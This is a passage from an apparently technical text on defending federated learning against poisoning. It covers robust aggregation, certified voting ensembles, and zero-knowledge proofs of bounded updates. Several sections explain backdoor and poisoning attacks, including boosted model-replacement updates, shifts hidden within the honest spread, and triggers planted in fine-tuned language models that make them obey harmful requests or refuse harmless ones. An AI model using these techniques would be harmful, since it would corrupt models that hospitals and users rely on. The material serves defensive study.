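Split keys and masks hide what a client sends, but they don't stop it from sending something harmful. In the earlier example, the smallest of three hospitals moved the shared weight from 1.00 to 5.03 by reporting a weight of 41.0. Secure aggregation would have added that number to the total like any other. Sending bad data or updates to damage or steer a model is called poisoning. To make poisoning harder, the server can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates.

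Suppose four honest clients submit changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to a weight, and an attacker submits 100. The mean is 20.8. The median, which is the middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the remaining 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which gives about 1.03.

Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad values that can push the result as far as an attacker likes. A single bad value can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point with n clients is 1/n. The median has a breakdown point of about one half. With two attackers among five clients, the median still lies between the lowest and highest honest values, but three attackers can set it to any value. A trimmed mean breaks down when there are more attackers than values dropped from each end. Without other information, no rule can tolerate attackers making up half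 or more of the clients, because the server could not know which clients were honest.

### What each rule computes and guarantees

Yin and colleagues analysed the first two rules in a paper whose title uses the computer science term "Byzantine", which describes a machine that may behave in any way at all. In Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, the server treats each weight separately. It sorts the clients' values for that weight and takes either the median or the mean of what remains after trimming. If n clients hold m examples each and a fraction α of them are attackers, the trimmed mean gives a model whose error is at most about

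α/√m + 1/√(nm)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from nm examples, and the first is what the attackers add. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and ten attackers, both terms are 0.01, so the attackers roughly double the error. The median's limit has an extra term of 1/m. For problems with a single, well-defined best model, no algorithm can beat the trimmed mean's rate. But the proof assumes that all clients draw their data independently from the same source, and that the server trims at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

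Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. Their earlier example showed how two colluders can defeat a server that picks the update closest to all the others. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. For n clients, of which up to f may be attackers, it gives update xᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each score covers two neighbours. The two clients at 1.0 each score 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the attacker scores more than 19,000.

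Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction if n is greater than 2f + 2. The proof also requires a reliable server, honest updates drawn from one distribution, and a true gradient that is long compared with the differences between honest updates. By their formula, with 100 clients and 20 attackers, the true gradient must be about 36 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. Larger batches help because averaging over b examples divides that distance by √b. If the typical distance between a single example's gradient and the true gradient equals the true gradient's length, each client needs batches of about 1,300 examples. The length requirement becomes harder to meet near the end of training because the true gradient shrinks.

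Norm clipping is simpler. The server shrinks any update longer than a limit M to length M, as in differential privacy, and then averages the updates as usual.

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 100 | Result if it sends −100 | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | −19.2 | No attackers |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | An honest majority with similar data |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.97 | No more attackers than values dropped from each end, and similar data |
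| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | n > 2f + 2, and honest updates that differ little |
| Clipping at 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | A well-chosen limit, since each attacker can still contribute up to M/n |

### Boosted updates that install a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes image classifiers that label cars with a racing stripe as birds, and word predictors that finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. An innocent user can trigger either backdoor without altering the input.

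Their attack, model replacement, exploits the arithmetic of averaging. The attacker trains a model w* that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. If the current shared model is w, the attacker sends the change

γ(w* − w)

where γ is the total amount of data in the round divided by the attacker's own. Averaging divides the change by γ again. When training has almost finished, the other clients' changes are close to zero, so the new shared model is almost exactly w*. The smallest hospital used the same trick to arrive at its report of 41.0. As *Attack of the Tails* (2020) points out, the attacker has to know the total amount of data in the round to choose γ.

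One attacker, selected in a single round, got the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Attackers who could only poison their training data had to control 400 participants to reach the same accuracy.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that Krum made their attack stronger. This is plausible because Krum selects one client's update and uses it unchanged. If Krum selects the attacker's update, honest clients' updates do not dilute it, so the attacker does not need to scale it up. To avoid other detectors, the attacker trained its model with a penalty for looking unusual.

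Clipping is a more natural defence against boosting. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested it in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Most honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even with one attacker in every round. At that limit, an attacker with an average amount of data can move the average update by only 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding a little random noise at that limit weakened the backdoor.

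The attack worked less well when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, partly because honest clients trained on correctly labelled 7s, which undid the damage. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker who could plan over many rounds might do better.

### Small shifts inside the honest spread

Robust rules limit the influence of updates that differ sharply from the rest, so an attacker can try to keep its updates close to the others. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far colluding clients can shift each weight before a median or trimmed mean excludes their updates.

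Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 clients. A majority is 26, so if two honest clients report values beyond the attackers' value, the attackers' value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues calculated that all 24 could report the honest mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. That shift is slightly too large, since usually only about one of the 26 honest clients would report a value beyond it. With a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, two would.

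The same trick works against Krum because models have so many weights. A typical honest update differs from the mean by about one standard deviation in every weight. If an attacker shifts every weight by half a standard deviation, its update is half as far from the mean as a typical honest one, so Krum may well select it. The attacker chooses the direction of all its small errors, whereas the honest clients' larger errors are random and tend to cancel.

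The attackers estimated the mean and spread of the updates from their own clients' data, so they did not have to see anyone else's updates. This works if everyone's data is similar. By controlling 20% of the clients, they cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%, and in other tests they installed backdoors without hurting normal accuracy. The attack also defeated Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with trimming.

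A median can fall within the range of honest values and still have the wrong sign. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients report gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction from the one the honest mean would give.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general method. In each round, their attacker estimates which way the model would have moved without an attack, then searches for updates that push it as far as possible the other way while getting past the server's rule. Against Krum, the attack raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. This result is consistent with the theory because proofs like Yin's, as Fang and colleagues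 pointed out, ignore constant factors that can make a great difference to a real model.

They also tried two extra defences, in which the server tests each update on its own validation data and discards those that increase the error rate or the loss. Checking the loss worked well against attacks designed for the trimmed mean but poorly against attacks designed for Krum. It also requires the server to have suitable data, which is a problem if the project was set up because nobody could collect such data.

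### Unusual clients and attackers can look the same

Most of these proofs assume that honest clients have similar data. But a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic will send quite different updates, and the server cannot reliably tell an unusual patient population from an attack.

Suppose that nine of ten hospitals report 1.0 and the tenth reports 5.0. The right average is 1.4 if the tenth is honest and 1.0 if it is an attacker. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it must be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them. Longer training won't help, because the hospitals' patients will still differ in the next round.

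Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version. Let δ be the fraction of attackers, and let ζ² limit the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there are cases in which its expected error is at least

Ω(δζ² / μ)

where μ measures how sharply the error rises around the best model, and Ω means "at least a constant times". The hospital example shows where δζ² comes from. If all ten hospitals are honest, ζ² is 1.44, and δ is 0.1 for one possible attacker, so δζ² is 0.144. The unavoidable squared error, 0.2² = 0.04, is roughly a quarter of that. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of argument, with two problems that have different solutions but look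 identical to the server.

Differences between clients can also lower the breakdown point. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allowed honest gradients to differ more when the model is far from its best. They limited the average squared difference to G² + B²‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the honest clients' average gradient. G therefore measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B measures how quickly disagreement grows away from it. They proved that a robust method can succeed only if

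f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and that even then its worst-case error ε satisfies

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f G² / (n − (2 + B²) f)

The breakdown point falls from the usual one half when B is zero to one quarter when B² is 2. With 100 clients and B² = 2, the minimum error rises sixfold between 10 and 20 attackers and sixfold again between 20 and 24, and with 25 attackers there is no limit on the error.

These are worst cases, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe an exception. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point, so honest clients disagree less as training goes on and attackers become easier to spot. They expect most realistic models to be large enough. This seems too optimistic for hospitals whose doctors label the same kind of scan differently, because no single model can agree with all of them.

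### The cost to clients with rare data

A rule that discards outliers can do harm even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The Krum and median models reached these scores despite learning only the two or three most common digits. Similarly, a hospital whose patients have a rare disease could contribute faithfully in every round, and the finished model could still have learned nothing about that disease.

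An attacker can make this worse by copying honest updates. In a second test, with balanced data, five of 25 clients sent exact copies of one honest client's updates. No filter could have identified the copies as dishonest from their contents, since the original was honest. Accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups and averages each group before applying a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance between inputs but can double the fraction that attackers have corrupted. Against the copying attack, bucketing raised Krum to 53.2% and the median to 78.6%. A form of clipping that shrinks each update towards a guess at the average reached 91.5% without bucketing. Clipping does better here because it limits an unusual client's contribution without excluding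 the client. However, it needs a well-chosen limit, and the lower bound also applies to it.

### How many clients a real attacker controls

Many of these experiments gave the attacker a fifth of the clients or more. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that this is unrealistic for phones. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at the paper's price of about $25 each. The paper put realistic limits at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who control the software that computes updates. Even 0.01% of Gboard's phones would be 100,000 phones, costing $2.5 million.

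Within these limits, clipping, trimming and Multi-Krum (which averages several of Krum's choices) kept the loss of accuracy to one percentage point or less on three datasets. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommended rules that need little computation, such as clipping, over more elaborate ones. They also called plain averaging highly robust, which is harder to accept because attackers with 0.01% of the clients reduced its accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4% on one dataset and from 86.6% to 82.9% on another. On a third, the reported loss is ten points in the paper's introduction but about two in its detailed results.

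Plain averaging did as well as it did because most rounds contained no attacker. With 50 clients per round, attackers who make up 0.01% of the population appear in about one round in 200. But Google's Gboard runs used 6,500 contributions per round, so nearly half the rounds would contain an attacker. One boosted update could then do serious damage under plain averaging. With clipping and equal weights, it could move the average by at most 1/6,500 of the clipping limit. Google's newer TEE system prevents boosting because phones upload data and the attested program computes the gradients, though phones can still send poisoned data.

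Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the largest such systems, but its argument about cost does not depend on who made it. The paper studied only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, not backdoors, though its conclusions sometimes suggest a wider scope. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor experiment, eight attackers among 80,000 participants (exactly 0.01%) succeeded half the time against plain averaging. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that clipping may stop such attackers, but Shejwalkar's experiments do not show whether it does.

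The paper also assumed that the provider blocks Sybil (fake) clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) challenged its cost estimate on this point, pricing a fake client at $1 and a hijacked one at $100. Against clipping, adding 179 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, and adding 1,458 reduced it by 17. Hijacking 170 clients cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by three points. Each fake client did less damage than a hijacked one, but fake clients achieved the same effect for much less money. The results do not show that an attacker could register that many fake clients. *BadSampler* (2024), another reply, accepted that earlier attacks had relied on unrealistic assumptions and presented a data-poisoning attack designed for the production settings that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

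For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues relied on contracts and professional IT staff. They thought an attacker was unlikely to control an organisation's training software for long, and contrasted such control with data breaches, which they described as short-lived thefts of information. The SharePoint attacks of 2025 don't fit that description well, because the intruders stole keys that let them return after the owner had repaired the flaw. If ten hospitals take part in training, an intruder who takes over one of them controls 10% of the clients.

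### Fine-tuning language models

Recent tests on language models use about ten clients. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, had ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tune three models of about seven billion parameters each. The malicious clients tried to make the models respond to a trigger by obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, writing negative text or misjudging the sentiment of a sentence.

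Two existing defences, FLAME and FreqFed, barely helped in many of these tests. In one attack that made Llama 2 write negative text, the trigger worked 92% of the time with plain averaging, 84% with FLAME and 94% with FreqFed. Chen and colleagues noticed that honest clients' updates varied in direction because their data differed, while attackers' updates were similar because the attackers shared a goal. Krum favours updates that are close to others, so this pattern could help coordinated attackers.

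FedGraph uses this pattern to detect attackers. The server links any two clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each client by three measures of its position in the resulting network, and discards clients whose positions differ from the majority's. This identified 95.5% of attackers on average and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest clients. In the Llama 2 example, the attack's success rate fell to zero. According to the abstract, success rates fell consistently below 10%, but the detailed results include 21% for one attack that made Llama 2 obey harmful requests and 18% for one that made it refuse harmless ones.

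An attacker who knew about FedGraph could try to make the updates from the clients they control less alike. Attackers may not need to coordinate, since *XFED* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on robust rules in which the attackers don't collude. FedGraph also requires access to every individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

A model can be backdoored even when no client is malicious. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied honest clients that had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from public or crowd-sourced data. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly". With ten clients and 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time on two language models. With 2% of the data poisoned, it worked more than 70% of the time.

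Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed once most of them did. The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is true only when most clients have poisoned data. Still, the estimates of how many phones an attacker can hijack do not apply here, because poison in one popular dataset is a common-cause failure that can turn a majority of honest clients into unwitting attackers. The paper cites an estimate that planting it costs no more than $100.

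### Influence below the breakdown point

Robust aggregation makes an attacker control more clients to do the same damage. It resembles a threshold scheme in that respect, but two holders in a 3-of-5 secret-sharing scheme learn nothing, whereas attackers below the breakdown point still have some influence. Suppose many honest clients' values for a weight follow a bell curve and all the attackers report values above it. The median then moves as follows:

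| Share of clients that are attackers | Shift in the median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |
| 50% or more | No limit |

The median has no special threshold at 10% or 20% attackers. At 40%, they can move it about as far as a typical honest client lies from the centre, even though the rule has not formally broken down. They can also choose the direction for every weight and push again in each round. With clipping, the attackers' influence grows in proportion to their number and there is no breakdown point, so the designer has to decide how much influence is acceptable. A stricter guarantee that a given number of attackers cannot change a particular prediction requires a different design, such as certified voting among separately trained models.

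## Voting among separately trained models

A median or a clipped average still gives a few malicious clients some influence over the shared model. Alternatively, clients can form separate groups that each train their own model, and the models vote on every prediction. If each client belongs to only one group, an attacker can influence at most one vote for each client it controls.

Papernot's suggestion to train several models on independent data pipelines relies on the same idea. Papernot also noted that mixing models can improve security, even though mixing different systems usually harms traditional computer security by adding complexity.

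### How a lead becomes a guarantee

Suppose 50 models classify a scan. "Benign" gets 34 votes, "malignant" 12 and "unclear" 4. At worst, each corrupted model takes a vote from "benign" and gives it to "malignant", which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then m corrupted models cannot change the answer as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2m

The lead here is 22 votes, so ten corrupted models could at most narrow the result to 24 against 22, without changing the winner. An eleventh could force a tie at 23, which many systems break by choosing whichever label comes first in a fixed list.

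Researchers call this guarantee a certificate. It holds no matter what the attackers send or how closely they cooperate, as long as each malicious client affects only one model. Training must also be repeatable, so that a group with no malicious clients produces exactly the same model whether or not other groups are attacked.

The vote resembles a threshold scheme in which the threshold changes with the input. An attacker must control at least 11 of the 50 models to change the answer for this scan, but a scan that splits them 26 to 24 has almost no protection. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote would classify correctly even with m attackers.

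### Dividing the training examples

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) applied this method to a single training set. A hash of each example decides which model trains on it. Because the hash depends only on that example, adding or deleting one example changes only one model's data. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it may affect two models.

They tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that the certificate covers for half the test images.

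| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote is right less than half the time |

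Voting works well on digits. Models trained on only 20 examples each are right half the time, but a vote among 3,000 of them is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples, and for them adding models reduces both the accuracy and the guarantee. A certificate can never cover more than half the number of models, and it gets near that limit only if nearly all the models agree.

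Some data also becomes less useful when it is split among models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied models that learn from the links in a network. Once the links were split among more than about 30 models, their vote did worse than a model that ignored the links.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificate by training several models on each example. Cleverer ways of dividing the data may not improve the defence much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn from as few examples as possible. That argument rests on an unproved conjecture, but it suggests looking for models that need less data.

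### Dividing the clients

A certificate that holds up to a given number of poisoned examples is of little use in federated learning, because one malicious client can poison all of its examples or ignore them and send any update it likes. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) gave a certificate that holds up to a given number of malicious clients instead. They trained 500 models to classify digits, each with ten clients picked at random from 1,000. With 20 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 88%. With plain federated averaging, one malicious client reduces certified accuracy to zero.

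In this design, a client belongs to five groups on average, so each attacker can corrupt several models. Certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients. With that many, a random group of ten has a 47% chance of including at least one malicious client, and even a unanimous vote among the 500 models is not enough evidence for a guarantee.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that assigns each client to exactly one group by hashing an ID that the client cannot change after registration. With 500 groups and the digits spread evenly across clients, certified accuracy on digits was 81% when 100 of the 1,000 clients were malicious. When clients held different mixes of digits, the best figure was 74%.

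Clients do no extra work in this version, because each one helps to train only one model and a small group's model needs fewer rounds. In one test, a group's model took fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a model shared by all clients. After training, however, somebody has to store 500 models and run them all for every prediction.

Small groups also weaken secure aggregation. If a hash assigns 1,000 clients to 500 groups, about one client in seven will be alone in its group, and the "sum" the server reads will be that client's own update. A designer who wants both protections has to use fewer, larger groups and accept a smaller certificate.

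Voting among groups is also less reliable when clients have very different data. Suppose one group has seen only the digits 0 and 1, and another only 2 and 3. Neither has learned to tell a 1 from a 2, so an unclear 2 gets one vote for 1 and one for 2. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes different kinds of client within each group. The server collects a trial update from every client, uses the updates to estimate which clients have similar data, and spreads similar clients across the groups. In tests where different kinds of client held entirely different classes of image, this method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

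The improvement weakens security. A hash assigns each client independently, but in CARVY-FL a false trial update could change how the server groups honest clients, and so affect several models at once. The certificate does not cover this risk because it treats the groups as fixed. Nakada and colleagues address the risk only partly, through tests with simulated attacks. Their server must also see individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

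### Fewer voters, or voters that need less data

The standard certificate assumes that an attacker who changes any of a model's training data controls its vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's vote. If ten models vote 7 to 3, the standard certificate guarantees the result against only one wrong label. But if changing any model's vote takes at least 20 wrong labels, an attacker needs at least 40 to change two votes and force a tie.

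On CIFAR-10, ten models with this better accounting withstood 219 wrong labels for the median image, while 1,000 models withstood 173. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had a better certificate than the ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues reasonably question whether heavy partitioning is necessary. But their results cover only wrong labels, and the main ones apply to an infinitely wide network. The pessimistic assumption is still right for federated learning with plain averaging, because one malicious client can control its group's model.

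Pretrained language models offer another way around the shortage of data because they can learn a task from few examples. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, so that each copy trained on only 100. Together the copies chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different tool, which is almost the maximum for 500 voters. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, instead of 0.3 seconds for one copy.

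Longer text is harder to protect, because a change to one word can affect every word after it. With 20 copies of another OLMo model voting on each token, the basic certificate guaranteed that an average of six tokens would stay the same if an attacker changed one training example. With nine changed examples, the average fell to half a token. In practice, voting can help even where there is no guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any certificate for 20 models could cover, the attack that worked best on a single model succeeded 49% of the time against that model and 6% of the time against the ensemble.

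### Votes that hide the training data

Voting can also limit what a model reveals about the people in its training data. PATE, the private training method mentioned at the start, does this in four steps, as Abadi and colleagues explain:

1. The data's owner divides it into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each.
2. A "student" model asks the teachers to label examples that are not private, and each teacher votes.
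3. An aggregator adds random noise to the count for each label and returns the label with the highest noisy count.
4. The student trains on these answers, and the owner can then discard the teachers.

A patient's record can influence only one teacher. In the earlier vote, removing the record could at most change the result from 34 against 12 to 33 against 13. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each count would largely hide that difference, yet it would reverse a lead of 22 only about once in a thousand votes, compared with about 39% of the time for a lead of 2. The student therefore gets reliable labels when the teachers agree, which is also when the answer depends least on any one record.

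Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the student must be trained on carefully chosen queries. After training, it can make any number of predictions without further privacy loss.

PATE still requires trusting the aggregator, which sees the exact vote counts and has to add the noise honestly. It also doesn't suit hospitals that refuse to show one another their models or their patients' scans. In 2021 Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, including Papernot, introduced CaPC (Confidential and Private Collaborative learning) for such organisations.

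Suppose a hospital wants other hospitals' models to classify a scan. It encrypts the scan with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the others. Each runs its own model on the encrypted scan, then works with the asking hospital to turn the result into two random-looking shares of a vote. The asking hospital keeps one share, and the answering hospital sends the other to a separate party called the privacy guardian. Neither share alone reveals the vote.

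The asking hospital's shares for "benign" might add up to 71 and the guardian's to 63, for a total of 134, which is 34 votes modulo 100. The guardian adds noise of, say, −2 to its own total. The two then use a cryptographic protocol to find the label with the most votes. Only the asking hospital learns the answer, and it can use such answers to train its own model. The hospitals don't have to agree on a shared model, so their models can have different designs.

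If the guardian and the asking hospital collude, they can combine their shares and read every hospital's vote without noise. CaPC also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. A guardian that added 30 to its total for "malignant" could change the answer, much as either server in a two-server system can change a sum.

### When the voters share a weakness

The certificate counts the votes that models actually cast, so it holds even if honest models make correlated mistakes. But it assumes that an attacker has to corrupt each model separately. If 50 hospitals fine-tune the same downloaded model, and an attacker has planted a backdoor in it, an input with the trigger could get all 50 votes for the attacker's answer. The formula would then certify the wrong answer as safe against 24 more corrupted models.

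All 500 voters in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment started from the same weights, and their certificate covers only the examples used for fine-tuning. Levine and Feizi also tested a version in which every model uses image features learned from the whole dataset without its labels. It withstood 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10, but its guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also alter the images. A shared base model, feature extractor or public dataset is a possible source of common-cause failure, however many models vote.

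When honest models make the same mistakes, voting becomes less accurate, though the certificate remains valid. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

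Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Anyone counting voters by supplier would have counted these two as independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) likewise calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models.

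When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

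A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent voters. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between repeated answers from the same model to estimation questions, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, which would make 15 models worth about 1.6.

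Models' results overlap less on some other tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 in which problems they got right. All these studies tested general-purpose language models, which learn from much the same public text. Models that hospitals train from scratch on their own patients may well differ more, while models that they fine-tune from one base probably differ less.

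Before relying on a vote, designers can give all the models the same test questions and check how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends repeating such measurements whenever a model changes. The test would not reveal a shared backdoor unless the questions happened to contain its trigger.

### Who counts the votes

The certificates for groups of clients protect against malicious clients but not against a malicious server. In the simplest arrangement, one server assigns clients to groups, coordinates every group's training, stores the models and counts their votes. An attacker who takes over that server can replace all the models, or announce a different winner even when the vote is 50 to 0.

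If each group had its own independently run server, the certificate would also cover corrupted servers. Each one would control one vote, so the scan with a lead of 22 could withstand ten corrupted servers. The count would still need protection. Each server could sign and publish its vote so that anyone could check the total, but this would reveal the exact votes that PATE's noise is meant to hide. Splitting the count, as CaPC does, keeps the votes secret but requires a way to detect false shares.

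## Checking updates that nobody is allowed to read

Secure aggregation is designed to keep the server from seeing individual updates, which makes poisoned ones hard to detect. Krum, the median and FedGraph all rely on comparing individual updates. Preventing the server from reading updates can therefore leave the model less protected against malicious changes.

The server can ask clients to clip their own updates, but an attacker will ignore the request. In *SAFELearning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) used a single attacker to plant a backdoor through Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol.

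In principle, servers could run Krum or a median on encrypted data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes general-purpose methods for doing this as too resource-intensive to be practical. It uses a simpler defence, a limit on the size of each update, because a client can prove that it has kept to the limit without revealing the update.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

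A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It often starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a value x, the client picks a random number r and publishes

C = gˣ hʳ

where g and h are public numbers. The client cannot later claim a different x, because finding another pair that produces the same C is too hard for an ordinary computer. The random r is necessary because anyone could otherwise calculate gˣ for every plausible x and look for a match. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so a checker can do some arithmetic on values it cannot see.

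Suppose a client's update is (3, −4), which has length 5, and the limit is 6. The client has to show that 3² + (−4)² is at most 36. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so the client can write the remaining 11 as 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². It then proves that the squares of all six numbers add up to exactly 36. For an update of (6, 5), whose squares add up to 61, the client would need four squares that add up to −25, which is impossible.

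Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use this method. A simplified version of their proof, modulo 101, goes like this:

1. The client writes its six numbers as v = (3, −4, 3, 1, 1, 0) and picks a random list, d = (7, 2, 5, 9, 4, 6). It commits to both lists, and to the products 2v·d = 82 and d·d = 9.
2. A hash of these commitments gives a random challenge, say 10, which the client could not have predicted.
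3. The client reveals w = v + 10d, which is (73, 16, 53, 91, 41, 60).
4. The server uses the commitments to confirm that w really is v + 10d, and that w·w equals 36 + 10 × 82 + 10² × 9. Both sides are 39 modulo 101.

The list w reveals nothing about the update, because for any v, some d would have produced the same w. If the squares did not add up to 36, the client could pass the check on at most two of the possible challenges. That is a real risk with 100 challenges but negligible in Armadillo, whose modulus has 253 bits.

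Clock arithmetic leaves a loophole, because the client with (6, 5) could add the numbers 8, 2, 2 and 2 to bring the sum of squares to 137, which is 36 modulo 101. Clients must therefore also prove that their numbers are too small for the total to wrap around.

### From Prio to ACORN

In *Prio* (2017), each client sends every server a share of its data and a share of a proof that the data follows a public rule. The servers check the proof by exchanging a few numbers, and the rule can be anything expressible as a calculation. The data stays private if at least one server is honest, but the check is reliable only if all of them are. In *PRoVEFL* (2026), Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues ran Prio with 200 clients and updates of 500,000 numbers. Each client needed 78 seconds of computing and sent 262 megabytes.

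RoFL needs only one server. Clients commit to their updates and use Bulletproofs to prove that the updates are within the size limit. These proofs stay short even for long updates, but the time to create and check them grows in proportion to the update's length, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024). In Kasyap and colleagues' tests, RoFL took 4,742 seconds for a model with 818,000 weights. RoFL also has to abandon the round when a proof fails, so one malicious client can block training by sending a bad proof every round.

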